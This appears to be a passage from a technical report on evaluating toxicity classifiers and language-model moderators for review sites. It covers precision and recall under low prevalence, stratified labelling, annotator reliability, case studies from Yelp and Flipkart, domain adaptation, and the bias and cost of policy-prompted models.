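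Precision also can't exceed prevalence divided by the flag rate, because a classifier can't correctly flag more toxic reviews than exist. If only 0.2% of the company reviews were toxic, at most 12% of Detoxify's flags could be right, whatever its recall. The 0.2% is a rough figure based on Yelp, which received about 21 million reviews worldwide in 2024 and removed more than 47,900 in the United States for inappropriate content (Yelp, 2025). That ratio is 0.23%, close to the one for 2025. Anonymous reviews of employers could well contain more abuse than reviews of restaurants.

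Rearranging the equation gives prevalence:

*p* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at the image-sharing site Pinterest. The correction needs a false positive rate measured on the same kind of text. With Detoxify's flag rate and a recall of 80%, a false positive rate of 1.0% implies a prevalence of 0.82%, and one of 1.5% implies 0.18%. A rate of 2% implies a negative prevalence, which is impossible. A researcher who used a false positive rate from tests on comments could therefore get a badly wrong estimate for reviews.

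### Labels for precision

Precision is the easier quantity to measure. The researcher draws flagged reviews at random, has people label them, and takes the share that are toxic. For a margin of error *m* with 95% confidence, the number of labels needed is about

*n* = 1.96² × *P*(1 − *P*) / *m*²,

where *P* is the expected precision. The number is highest when *P* is 50%. In that case a margin of 10 percentage points takes 96 labels, 5 points takes 384 and 3 points takes 1,067.

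Detoxify flagged only 7,224 company reviews, so labeling a random sample of about 365 would give the share that are toxic with a margin of error of 5 points. Far fewer labels would be enough to tell which of the first two rows in the table is closer to the truth. Among 20 randomly chosen flagged reviews, about 2 would be toxic if the first row is right, and 17 or 18 if the second is.

### Labels for recall

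Recall also depends on the toxic reviews that the classifier missed, which are scattered among a huge number of harmless ones. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) studies how to find them with reasonable effort. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy.

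The researchers built a filter that removed any comment in Civil Comments that contained one of ten keywords. It classified nearly 95% of comments correctly, but it caught only 33% of the toxic ones, and 58% of the comments it removed were toxic.

They also calculated how many randomly chosen texts people must label to estimate a prevalence to within 20% of its true value:

| Prevalence | Labels needed |
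|---|---|
| 10% | 865 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |

Recall depends on the share of toxic texts among those the classifier did not flag. If the first row of the flag-rate table were correct, Detoxify would have missed about 176 toxic reviews among 431,939, or 0.04%. Estimating that share to within 20% would require labeling roughly 150,000 reviews, even after accounting for the collection's limited size.

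Sampling by score band, a form of stratified sampling, reduces the cost. The researcher divides the reviews into bands by toxicity score, labels a random sample from each band, and multiplies the toxic share in each sample by the size of its band. Here is a made-up example with 100,000 reviews and a threshold of 0.5:

| Score | Reviews | Labelled | Toxic in sample | Estimated toxic reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
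| 0.5 or more (flagged) | 1,600 | 400 | 160 | 640 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 2,400 | 600 | 60 | 240 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 16,000 | 800 | 4 | 80 |
| Below 0.05 | 80,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Precision is 160/400, or 40%. The classifier caught an estimated 640 of 960 toxic reviews, so recall is 67%. A simple random sample of 2,800 reviews would have contained only about 45 flagged reviews and 27 toxic ones.

The estimate is least certain in the bottom band. When a sample of *n* texts contains no toxic ones, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here is 0.3%. At that share, the classifier would miss 240 more toxic reviews and its recall would be 53%. Toxic reviews could well fall in this band, because classifiers often give low scores to indirect abuse.

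One remedy is to form the bands with a different classifier from the one under test, as Wei and colleagues did when they used a RoBERTa model to look for comments that their keyword filter had missed. A poor choice of model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, since people decide every label. A small pilot round in each band helps too. The best allocation gives each band labels in proportion to

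*N* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)),

where *N* is the number of reviews in the band and *s* the share that are toxic. The pilot round supplies a first estimate of *s*.

On Civil Comments, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. On six Reddit communities, it needed 15% to 42% fewer labels, even though the model that formed the bands was trained on a different community. This is encouraging for reviews, where the bands would also have to come from a model trained on other text.

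### Adding reviews that mention identities or risky products

A sample drawn only by score will contain few reviews that mention any one identity group. If an identity term occurs in 500 of 100,000 reviews, a random sample of 1,000 will include about five of them, too few to estimate the false alarm rate for reviews containing that term. Researchers can deliberately label more of these reviews, as long as they weight each label by the number of reviews it represents.

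Suppose people label 400 of the 500 reviews with the term and 600 of the other 99,500. Each label in the first group stands for 1.25 reviews and each in the second for about 166. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all the reviews are harmless and that the classifier flagged 40 of the 400 and 6 of the 600. The overall false positive rate is then

(40 × 1.25 + 6 × 166) / 100,000 ≈ 1.05%.

Without the weights, it would appear to be 46/1,000, or 4.6%. The same sample gives the rates for the two groups, 10% and 1%, and could be used to calculate the subgroup versions of AUC if each group had enough toxic reviews. Rates for product categories with risky vocabulary, such as insecticides and kitchen knives, can be measured the same way.

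Dobi and colleagues use similar weights at Pinterest, where items with high risk scores are more likely to enter the daily sample. This made the share of violating items in their samples 6 to 11 times as high in three policy areas. In a simulation, moderate oversampling narrowed the margin of error by 46%. Extreme oversampling made the margin almost three times as wide as moderate oversampling did, because a few labels with very large weights dominated the result.

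Pinterest also weights each item by how often people saw it. A review site can do the same to measure the share of views that go to toxic reviews, rather than the share of reviews that are toxic. The two can differ a lot if moderators quickly remove toxic reviews that become popular.

### Making the labels reliable

Annotators need a written rule, based on the site's policy, that says how to label swearing at a product, contempt for a named employee, quoted abuse and complaints of discrimination. If they answer separate questions, such as whether the review contains profanity and whether it attacks a person or a group, the researcher can recalculate precision under another site's rules without new labels. Annotators should not see the classifier's score, because it could sway them.

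Small labelling errors matter most in the low bands. Suppose annotators wrongly label as toxic 5 of the 1,000 reviews in the bottom band of the earlier example. Each label there stands for 80 reviews, so these errors add 400 nonexistent toxic reviews to the estimate and lower estimated recall from 67% to 47%. It is worth having more people check every review that any annotator labels toxic in those bands.

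Using several annotators reduces such errors. If each is wrong 10% of the time and they err independently, the majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time with three annotators and 0.9% with five. In practice, annotators tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous reviews, so the improvement will be smaller.

Some disagreement between annotators reflects different views of what is rude, and a majority vote hides it. If all three annotators call 100 of 400 flagged reviews toxic, at least two call 160 toxic, and at least one calls 240 toxic, precision is 25%, 40% or 60%, depending on how many annotators must agree. Reporting all three figures shows how much the result depends on borderline cases.

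User reports cannot replace these labels. In 2023, Yelp users and business owners in the United States reported 551,900 reviews, and moderators removed 38% of them. Only 14% of those removals, or about 5% of all reported reviews, were for threats, lewdness or hate speech. Many of the other removals involved conflicts of interest or reviewers who had not been customers.

Language models can label far more text than people can. Pinterest replaced most human labelling for prevalence estimates with a language model, after staff had checked the model's labels against majority votes of three people. Staff still label a random part of each day's sample. Such checks are essential when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the acceptable ones, about half of the items marked as violations are actually acceptable.

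### How Yelp tested its own classifier

Yelp's engineers have given the best public account of testing a classifier on reviews. They wanted to detect hate speech, lewdness, threats and extreme personal attacks, a narrower target than toxicity. They started with reviews that moderators had removed after complaints and reviews that Yelp's older systems had caught. Moderators scored how severe each one was, and the engineers combined the most severe with reviews that followed the rules.

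The engineers then added reviews with similar meanings, which they found by comparing a language model's representations of the texts. Many inappropriate reviews had no label for the kind of abuse they contained, so the engineers used language models to sort these reviews by type, then adjusted the number of each type. Finally, they fine-tuned a downloaded language model to separate appropriate reviews from inappropriate ones.

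The model did well on a balanced test set, but such a test can make a good threshold and a bad one look alike, as in this made-up comparison:

| | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 50% prevalence | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 90% | 1% | 98.9% | 48% | 15% |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 0.02% | 99.97% | 97% | 86% |

This is why the engineers chose their threshold on mock traffic at several prevalences. Such a test needs a lot of harmless text. To reach 90% precision at 0.2% prevalence and 80% recall, a classifier can wrongly flag at most about one harmless review in 5,600. Even if it wrongly flagged none of them in the test, the engineers would need about 17,000 harmless reviews to be 95% confident that its false positive rate was that low.

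Mock traffic corrects for prevalence but not for how the examples were chosen. Yelp's engineers selected the most severe cases, which are probably easier to detect than borderline ones. Their examples also came from abuse that had already been detected, so a test on similar data would be a poor measure of how well a classifier catches abuse that was previously missed.

In 2023, Yelp's moderators stopped more than 23,600 reviews that the model had flagged in live use. Yelp removed another 28,800 that users had reported for similar reasons, so the model's flags led to about 45% of the combined total. In 2024, the model's flags led to 24,500 of the 47,900 removals for inappropriate content, or 51%. These percentages don't measure the model's recall, because the totals exclude abuse that nobody found and may include reviews older than the model. Yelp has not said how many flagged reviews its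 moderators approved, a figure needed to calculate the model's precision.

### Estimates without new labels

Several methods try to predict a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled text. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no such method can work for every kind of shift between the training data and new text, because it is impossible to tell from unlabelled reviews which kind has happened. Each method therefore has to assume something about what has stayed the same.

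One method estimates the error rate from the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. Suppose a classifier mislabels 6% of comments, and its confidence is below 0.8 on 6% of comments. If its confidence is below 0.8 on 9% of reviews, the method predicts that it will mislabel 9% of reviews. The method's accuracy predictions were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points for models that predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews, and by about 7 points for models that predicted toxicity in Civil Comments.

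Even an error of 1.6 points is too large when toxicity is rare. Between the first two rows of the flag-rate table, Detoxify's accuracy would differ by less than one point, from 98.5% to 99.4%, but its precision would rise from 10% to 88%.

Unlabelled text can make error-rate estimates from a few labels more accurate. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) introduces *Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation*, which fits a statistical model to the scores of several classifiers and a small set of labels. Across four fields, including content moderation, the method's estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labels alone.

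A site can also reuse labels over time. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, had crowdworkers label comments about news from August 2021 and worked out how often comments with a given Perspective score were toxic. They then used Perspective's scores to estimate the share of comments that were toxic in each week of 2022. The estimates averaged about 8% on Reddit, 9% on Twitter and 13% on YouTube.

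Estimating the share of toxic reviews from classifier scores requires an assumption about what stays the same between datasets. One assumption is that a given score, such as 0.7, always means the same chance of toxicity. Another is that toxic and harmless texts each keep the same spread of scores while their proportions change. In simulations with a weak classifier, the wrong assumption gave estimates of 98% when the true prevalence was 33% and 24% when it was 60%. With a strong classifier, it caused errors of only 3 to 7 percentage points. Either assumption might hold from one month of reviews to the next, but both could easily fail when moving from comments to reviews.

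### When two classifiers agree

Researchers sometimes run a second toxicity classifier and take agreement as a sign that the first is accurate. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, scored five million political tweets with Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service. Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with OpenAI's.

Those figures show that the tools rank tweets similarly, which is useful for checking whether a finding depends on the choice of tool, but the rankings could still be wrong. Perspective and Detoxify were both trained on comments that Jigsaw paid people to label, so they may share false associations. For example, both might wrongly rate a hotel review as toxic because it contains the word "gay".

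Correlation also doesn't reflect the level of the scores. The average tweet scored 0.19 on Perspective and 0.11 on Detoxify, so the same threshold could flag different numbers of tweets. Counting how often two classifiers give the same label is no better when flags are rare, because two classifiers that each flag 1.6% of reviews will agree on at least 96.8% of them, even if they never flag the same one.

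Garg and colleagues tested a method that trains two copies of a model on the same data with different random settings and uses the share of texts on which they disagree as an estimate of their error. The estimate was off by an average of about 17 points on Civil Comments and 18 on Amazon reviews. Models trained on the same data probably make many of the same mistakes, which this method cannot detect.

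Polling several language models has a similar weakness, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if both were generally accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Neither study involved toxicity, but models could also share errors when labeling reviews.

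Disagreement between classifiers is still useful for choosing which reviews to label. When one classifier flags a review and another passes it, one of them is wrong, so these reviews are informative to label. Annotators also need to label a random sample of the reviews on which the classifiers agree, because any errors the classifiers share will be there.

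## Do training on reviews and language-model moderators solve the problem?

Both approaches solve part of the problem. Training on reviews teaches a classifier how people write about products. A language model can instead follow a site's written rules, including a rule that harsh criticism of a product is acceptable. However, the published results for review-trained systems don't report errors on abuse separately, and the evidence on language models comes mostly from test sentences, social media and developers' discussions.

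### Flipkart's classifier

Flipkart rejects reviews for profanity, gibberish, irrelevance, contact details and star ratings that contradict the text. Nayak and Garera built one BERT model to detect all of these. They pretrained it on about a billion tokens (words and word fragments) of reviews and product descriptions, using a new vocabulary suited to shopping and emojis. They then fine-tuned both this model and the public version of BERT on the same labelled reviews and compared the two.

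| Labelled reviews | F1, public BERT | F1, Flipkart's BERT | Sent to moderators, public BERT | Sent to moderators, Flipkart's BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 76.69 | 80.36 | 12.1% | 9.02% |
| 34,080,768 | 86.17 | 87.06 | 6.21% | 5.67% |

Pretraining on reviews raised F1 by 3.67 points with the small set of labels (the paper reports the relative increase, 4.78%) but by only 0.89 points with the large one. Adding labels helped more than pretraining, raising the F1 of public BERT by 9.48 points. A site with few labels therefore has the most to gain from pretraining on its own unlabelled reviews.

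These F1 scores average over all the reasons for rejection, so they do not show how much abuse the model caught or how many harmless reviews it rejected as abusive. Every model in the table was also trained on labelled Flipkart reviews, so there is no comparison with a classifier trained on comments.

Adding the product's category raised F1 to 88.45. Flipkart's model used the category only to judge whether a review was relevant to the product, so this gain is only weak evidence that the category would help detect abuse. It could still help a toxicity classifier, for example by showing that a review containing "kills" is about an insecticide.

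The final model sends 5.89% of reviews to moderators, compared with 23% under the previous system of rules and simpler models. Pretraining on reviews explains little of this drop, because public BERT would have sent only 6.21%.

Flipkart also checks reviews against lists of profanity, racial slurs, religious phrases and political content. The list of religious phrases could block a harmless review of a prayer book, even if the model classifies the review correctly. Yelp also fine-tuned its model on reviews, but it has not published a false positive rate either.

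### Adapting a classifier without erasing what it learned

A site with few labelled reviews could take a classifier trained on comments and continue training it on reviews. But the new training could change the weights that the classifier uses to recognise abuse in comments. This could matter even if the site doesn't need accuracy on Wikipedia comments, because those comments may be its main source of examples of abuse. If the classifier loses what it learned from them, it could miss abusive reviews.

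*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) measured this loss by training a multilingual version of BERT on the OLID tweets and testing it on MLMA, a hate speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. Macro F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA. Because both are in English, the paper attributes this drop of 0.364 to the change of dataset. Changing the language as well lowered the score by less, a further 0.065 in French and 0.177 in Arabic.

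They then adapted the classifier in several ways:

| Training | OLID | MLMA English | MLMA French | MLMA Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID only | 0.795 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
| Continued on 500 examples in one language | 0.435 to 0.655 | 0.510 | 0.608 | 0.684 |
| Joint training on merged data | 0.763 | 0.512 | 0.563 | 0.650 |
| Continued on all MLMA training data, with replay | 0.754 | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.679 |

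Continuing training on 500 new examples lowered performance on OLID by 14 to 36 points. Three methods that kept some of the original data in training, two of which are in the table, lowered it by only 3.2 to 4.1 points. The researchers report that the drop from the 500 examples was 4 to 9 times as large as the drop from the other methods.

One of those methods, experience replay, mixes a sample of the original training data into the new data, so that training penalises errors on both. This experiment used 30 replayed tweets for every 100 new examples. Replay did not prevent all forgetting. Macro F1 on OLID fell by only 4.1 points, but recall on offensive tweets fell from 67.9% to 50.0%.

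The mix of labels in MLMA may explain much of the damage. Under the researchers' rules, 88% of the English test examples were offensive, 80% of the French and 73% of the Arabic. Flagging everything would have given macro F1 scores of about 0.47, 0.44 and 0.42, all higher than the unadapted classifier's. A model trained on 500 such examples can learn to flag nearly everything, which sharply lowers its score on OLID, where only about a third of tweets are offensive. One of the three English runs scored 0.248 on OLID, about what a classifier that flags everything would get. That model may still have recognised insults but started flagging harmless tweets as well.

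Reviews have the opposite imbalance, because few are toxic. If 0.2% are toxic, 500 random reviews will contain about one, and a classifier trained on them could learn to flag nothing. To find enough examples, a site would have to search for abusive reviews to label, or for the classifier's mistakes, as in the study of four Chinese platforms.

### Training methods that discourage shortcuts

Other methods try to stop a classifier from relying on single words without removing those words from the training data, as NLPGuard does. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues proposed one of them, entropy-based attention regularisation, in 2022. In BERT, each word's representation is a mixture of information from all the words in the text, and numbers called attention weights set the proportions. If *aᵢⱼ* is the weight that word *i* gives to word *j*, the entropy of word *i* is

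*Hᵢ* = −Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ* ln *aᵢⱼ*.

In a four-word text, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while four equal weights have an entropy of 1.39. A word with low entropy draws on very little of its context, which can be a sign that the classifier has memorised it. The method therefore trains the classifier to minimise

classification error − α × average entropy,

where α sets how strongly it rewards the use of context. It needs no list of identity terms and no text from the new domain. But it assumes that the classifier can interpret the context. Paying more attention to "desk" will not help with "black desk" if the classifier never learned that furniture has colours.

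Group-robust training requires the developer to divide the training texts into groups, such as toxic and non-toxic comments with and without an identity term. Ordinary training minimises the average error, whereas group-robust training minimises the error of the worst group:

minimise over classifiers: max over groups *g* of *L_g*,

where *L_g* is the average loss, a measure of error, in group *g*. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments contain an identity term. Classifier A mislabels 40% of those and 5% of the rest, for an overall error of 5.35%. Classifier B mislabels 10% and 6%, for an overall error of 6.04%. Ordinary training prefers A and group-robust training prefers B.

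A low loss on the worst group helps in a new domain because the average loss on any mixture of the same groups can be no higher. This limit would hold for reviews if they differed from comments only in how often each group occurred. But a review of a black desk is unlike the comments in any of the groups, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, used the worst-group objective to decide how much to trust each annotator when several label the same text. Their method beat the alternatives they tested in both average and worst-group accuracy on questions to chatbots, chatbot responses and HateXplain. It requires a small set of reliably labelled texts from the same population as the training data. For a classifier trained on comments, these texts would also be comments, so the method could remove shortcuts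 that fail on comments but leave ones that fail only on reviews.

### Giving a language model the rules

A site can also write its policy in ordinary language and send it with each review to a language model, which returns a label. If the site decides to allow swearing about products, it edits a sentence of the policy instead of relabelling thousands of reviews.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test. Google researchers gave policies to the company's PaLM 2 models and tested them on comments that its own raters had judged. The best prompt was 91.1% accurate for hate speech and 90.1% for harassment, on sets with equal numbers of violating and acceptable comments. If the errors were split evenly between violating and acceptable comments, and only 0.2% of texts broke the rules, about 2% of flags would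 be correct.

Google therefore found the model more useful as a filter. In a pilot on a real review queue, it cleared 41.5% of the items as acceptable while sending 95.1% of the violations to human raters. When the model highlighted relevant passages for the raters, their precision and recall rose by 9 to 11 percentage points.

Researchers and companies have since built smaller models to follow policies. CoPE, from the company Zentropi, is a free model with 9 billion parameters (internal weights). In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained it on contradictory examples to make it interpret the policy instead of memorising one. They report that, in their own tests, it matched or beat much larger models across seven kinds of harm, including harassment and toxicity.

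OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are also free to download. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model had an F1 of 82.9% on an OpenAI moderation dataset and 79.3% on questions to a chatbot. When it received several policies at once, it got every label right for only 46.3% of texts. This is a strict measure, on which the much larger GPT-5 scored 43.2%. The report does not include a false positive rate for identity terms.

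### Identity terms and language models

On test sentences, general-purpose language models raise fewer false alarms over identity terms than the older classifiers did. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Meta's Llama 3 wrongly flagged, on average, 8% of HateCheck's neutral mentions of a group and 15% of its positive ones. Perspective wrongly flagged 16% and 46% in 2020. But Llama 3 also flagged 94% of sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, so it too could wrongly flag reports of discrimination.

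Newer models do better. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four models from Chinese companies on HateCheck (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences labelled correctly, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. But one model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 16% of the quotations.

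Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people but no more than 3.6% for any other group. Part of the gap arose because the test, HateCheck, includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. Sentences with these slurs made up eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people. On sentences that were identical except for the group named, the error rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points higher than the average for the other groups.

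The clearest bias was in how often the models missed abuse. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4's output described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. A sexist remark about a waitress in a restaurant review could easily be missed in the same way.

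Good results on HateCheck may not carry over to reviews, and its definition of hate speech differs from what a review site needs. All four models flagged "You are human garbage". HateCheck counts this as an error because the insult names no protected group, but a site that forbids abuse of staff would want it flagged.

### Text from new sources

The most encouraging result on unfamiliar text comes from *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*. Researchers used Ministral, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to label discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their prompt defined toxicity for that setting and distinguished hostility toward people from harsh words about code. A review site would similarly need to distinguish hostility toward staff from harsh words about products.

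Ministral was tested on 314 conversations from another research team's dataset, 71 of them toxic. It labelled 297 correctly and had a weighted F1 of 0.96. The details given about its 17 errors imply that it caught between 82% and 96% of the toxic conversations and wrongly flagged between 1.6% and 5.8% of the others. These conversations were new to the researchers' system but also came from GitHub, so the result doesn't show that the prompt would work in a new domain.

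The researchers then ran Ministral on 124,757 conversations, and it flagged 805. A second program picked out 1,874 doubtful cases using Ministral's scores for features such as escalation and subtle criticism. People checked these and changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. They also checked a sample of the rest and found that 7 of 200 flags were wrong. Based on both checks, Ministral seems to have wrongly flagged only about 0.03% of non-toxic conversations, a rate low enough for it to be useful even where toxicity is rare.

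Ministral's misses are harder to count. In a sample of 4,800 conversations that both Ministral and the second program had passed as non-toxic, people found 4 toxic ones. That rate, 0.08%, implies about 100 toxic conversations across the whole collection in addition to the 946 in the final dataset. These estimates may also make the model look more accurate than it is, because the people who checked the doubtful cases could see its label and explanation, and those who checked the sample followed the same procedure.

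A larger model isn't necessarily better at detecting toxicity. Nemotron-3-Super, with 120 billion parameters, correctly classified all 696 non-toxic conversations in an earlier GitHub dataset but only 101 of the 202 toxic ones.

Language models do worse when the rules are specific to a community. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) cites results from PluRule, a benchmark built from the written rules of Reddit communities. The model must name the rule each comment breaks or answer "none". Half of the comments are acceptable, so always answering "none" scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored between 54% and 58%, depending on its settings and how much of the discussion it was given. In one of these tests, it wrongly flagged 31% of the acceptable comments. Many of the rules have nothing to do with abuse, and newer models may do better, but models could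 have similar trouble with a review site's own rules.

Showing a model past moderation decisions can help. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, which reads instructions as a language model does but returns a choice and a probability instead of writing an answer. Showing it the five most similar comments that moderators had already judged raised its score on PluRule from 48.4% to 53.6%, and from 52.7% to 65.1% in the six largest communities. A similar model, Laya, gained 1.4 points in the first test and lost 1.4 in the second. Review sites have many past decisions to use, but the model could copy any bias in them.

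A language model is not always better than a classifier trained on comments. In Mazzoni and Failla's tests on the OLID tweets, Detoxify's original version had an accuracy of 79.7% and an F1 of 64.3%, while Jev, given no examples, had 74.4% and 66.1%.

The 550 texts that *Abusive text transformation using LLMs* calls reviews are posts from Reddit, 4chan and Twitter, so the paper does not directly test language models on reviews. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash classified 81.5% of the texts correctly, and a small version of Llama 3 classified 78% correctly. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 96% between batches of 25. The paper gives no false positive rate for this test. It also prints the prompt for rewriting abuse instead of the one for detecting it, so it is unclear what the models counted as abusive.

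### Sensitivity to the wording of a policy

An editable policy is useful only if the model follows it. Wang and Song repeated their test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the extra misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. These changes are small enough to be due to chance.

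Because the same definition doesn't mention immigrants, Hy4's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It passed 13 hateful statements that it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. If a review site forbids abuse of "employees", a model could similarly pass abuse of owners or other customers.

In the tests on reclaimed slurs in *Policy Over Purpose*, adding definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. A plausible explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence that it applied the policy. After each change of wording, a site would have to rerun the model on a fixed set of labelled reviews and count the decisions that changed.

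A language model's stated confidence does not reliably flag its mistakes. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors. In the GitHub study, having people check low-confidence cases would have caught only 14% of Ministral's errors on the earlier dataset. Checking the cases where a second language model disagreed with it would have caught 5%. The program trained on features such as escalation caught 69%.

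### Cost

Some sites can afford to run a language model on every review. In 2024, Thomas and colleagues gave Google's price as $0.0005 per thousand characters and estimated that human labels cost on the order of 100 times as much. A Yelp review averages about 450 characters. If a 5,000-character policy were attached to each review, processing the 22 million reviews contributed to Yelp in 2025 would have cost about $60,000 at that price, mostly for processing the policy again with each review.

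Speed and hardware can matter more than price. Flipkart's system handles 95% of requests within 120 milliseconds on two ordinary processor cores. CoPE takes less than 200 milliseconds but runs on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard takes too much time and computing power to run easily on all of a platform's content, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate.

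OpenAI's solution is to run small, fast classifiers first and use its larger model only on the texts they select. On a review site, this could remove many false alarms with little use of the larger model. In the company-review study, a language model would have had to read only the 7,348 of 878,326 pros and cons that Detoxify flagged. But the language model cannot catch abuse that the classifier does not pass on. If the classifier catches 60% of abusive reviews and the language model confirms 90% of those, the site catches 54%. The remark about the restaurant cooking a dog might never reach the language model because it contains no offensive words.
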